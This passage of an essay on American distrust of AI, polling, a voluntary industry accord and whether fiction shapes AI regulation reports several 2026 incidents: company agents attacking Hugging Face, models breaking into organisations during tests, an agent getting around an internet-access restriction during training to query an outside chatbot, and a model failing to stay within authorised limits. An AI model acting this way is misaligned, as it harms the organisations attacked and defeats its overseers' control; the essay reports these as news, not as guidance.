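Distrust has so far produced more demand for rules than actual rules. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In the same poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Democrats and Republicans differ on how serious the danger is. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious.

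On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence". It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but nobody can enforce it in court. A few days earlier, Trump had said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

Distrust may have more effect locally. About two thirds of Americans oppose new data centres, which house the computers AI runs on, and iDNES.cz reports that the subject became important in the autumn election campaigns in Ohio and Michigan. A data centre needs land, power and usually local permission, so opponents have a better chance of blocking one than of blocking a piece of software. Suffolk County was in a similar position with the Shoreham nuclear plant.

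The companies did pause some work in 2026, but mainly because their own systems had failed. In August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, said at the end of August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training for several weeks.

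In September an OpenAI agent got around a restriction on internet access during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. It said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

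These decisions show that companies could still pause in 2026, despite the money at stake. In a sense they also support the claim about trust, because OpenAI stopped when it no longer trusted its own models enough. But that decision reflected the trust of a few engineers and executives with direct evidence, which is very different from the public's general feeling about AI. The clearest cases also involved training runs and an unreleased model, and withdrawing a system that millions of people already rely on would be harder.

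Competition limits how long any company will pause alone. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to coordinate its pace. He also committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

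Outside evaluators are useful because they make trust less necessary. Customers can't inspect a laboratory, but an evaluator with full access can inspect it and tell the public what it finds. How well this works depends on what evaluators are allowed to see and publish, and on whether anyone has to act on their findings. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had limited time at OpenAI and were restricted in what they could publish.

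### Where fiction enters

For fiction to affect control over later systems, it would have to change how much people trust AI, and that trust would have to change what they use, forbid or pay for. Both links are weak, so the overall effect is weaker than either.

The Chapman survey found a correlation of 0.06 between watching science fiction and fearing AI. If fear is the only link between watching science fiction and wanting strict rules, and if fear and wanting strict rules have a correlation of 0.5, which is a generous assumption, we would expect a correlation of about 0.03 between watching science fiction and wanting strict rules. Watching science fiction would then account for less than 0.1% of the variation in support for strict rules. Even people who want strict rules may not get them, as the voluntary accord shows.

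Fiction also can't easily explain why American opinion has changed so fast. Skynet was just as famous in 2021 as in 2026, but in 2026 real AI agents were attacking companies. When Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. If their fears came from *The Terminator*, we would expect more of them to choose the agents.

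People can take a name for what they distrust from a story, though. In 1992 Paul Lewis, an English professor in Boston, called genetically modified crops "Frankenfood" in a letter to the *New York Times*, and campaigners used the word for years. It probably made their case more memorable, but Europe's farmers and shoppers had other reasons for suspicion. Americans knew the word too, so it probably doesn't explain European distrust by itself.

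E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) is the story that best fits the danger of dependence. In it, people live underground and rely on a vast Machine for food, air and conversation, and nobody alive understands the whole of it. The Machine eventually stops working, though it never rebels. When it starts to break down, people complain to the committee in charge of repairs and learn that the repair apparatus is broken too. Bainbridge described much the same problem in 1983, when she asked who would notice if the alarm system stopped working.
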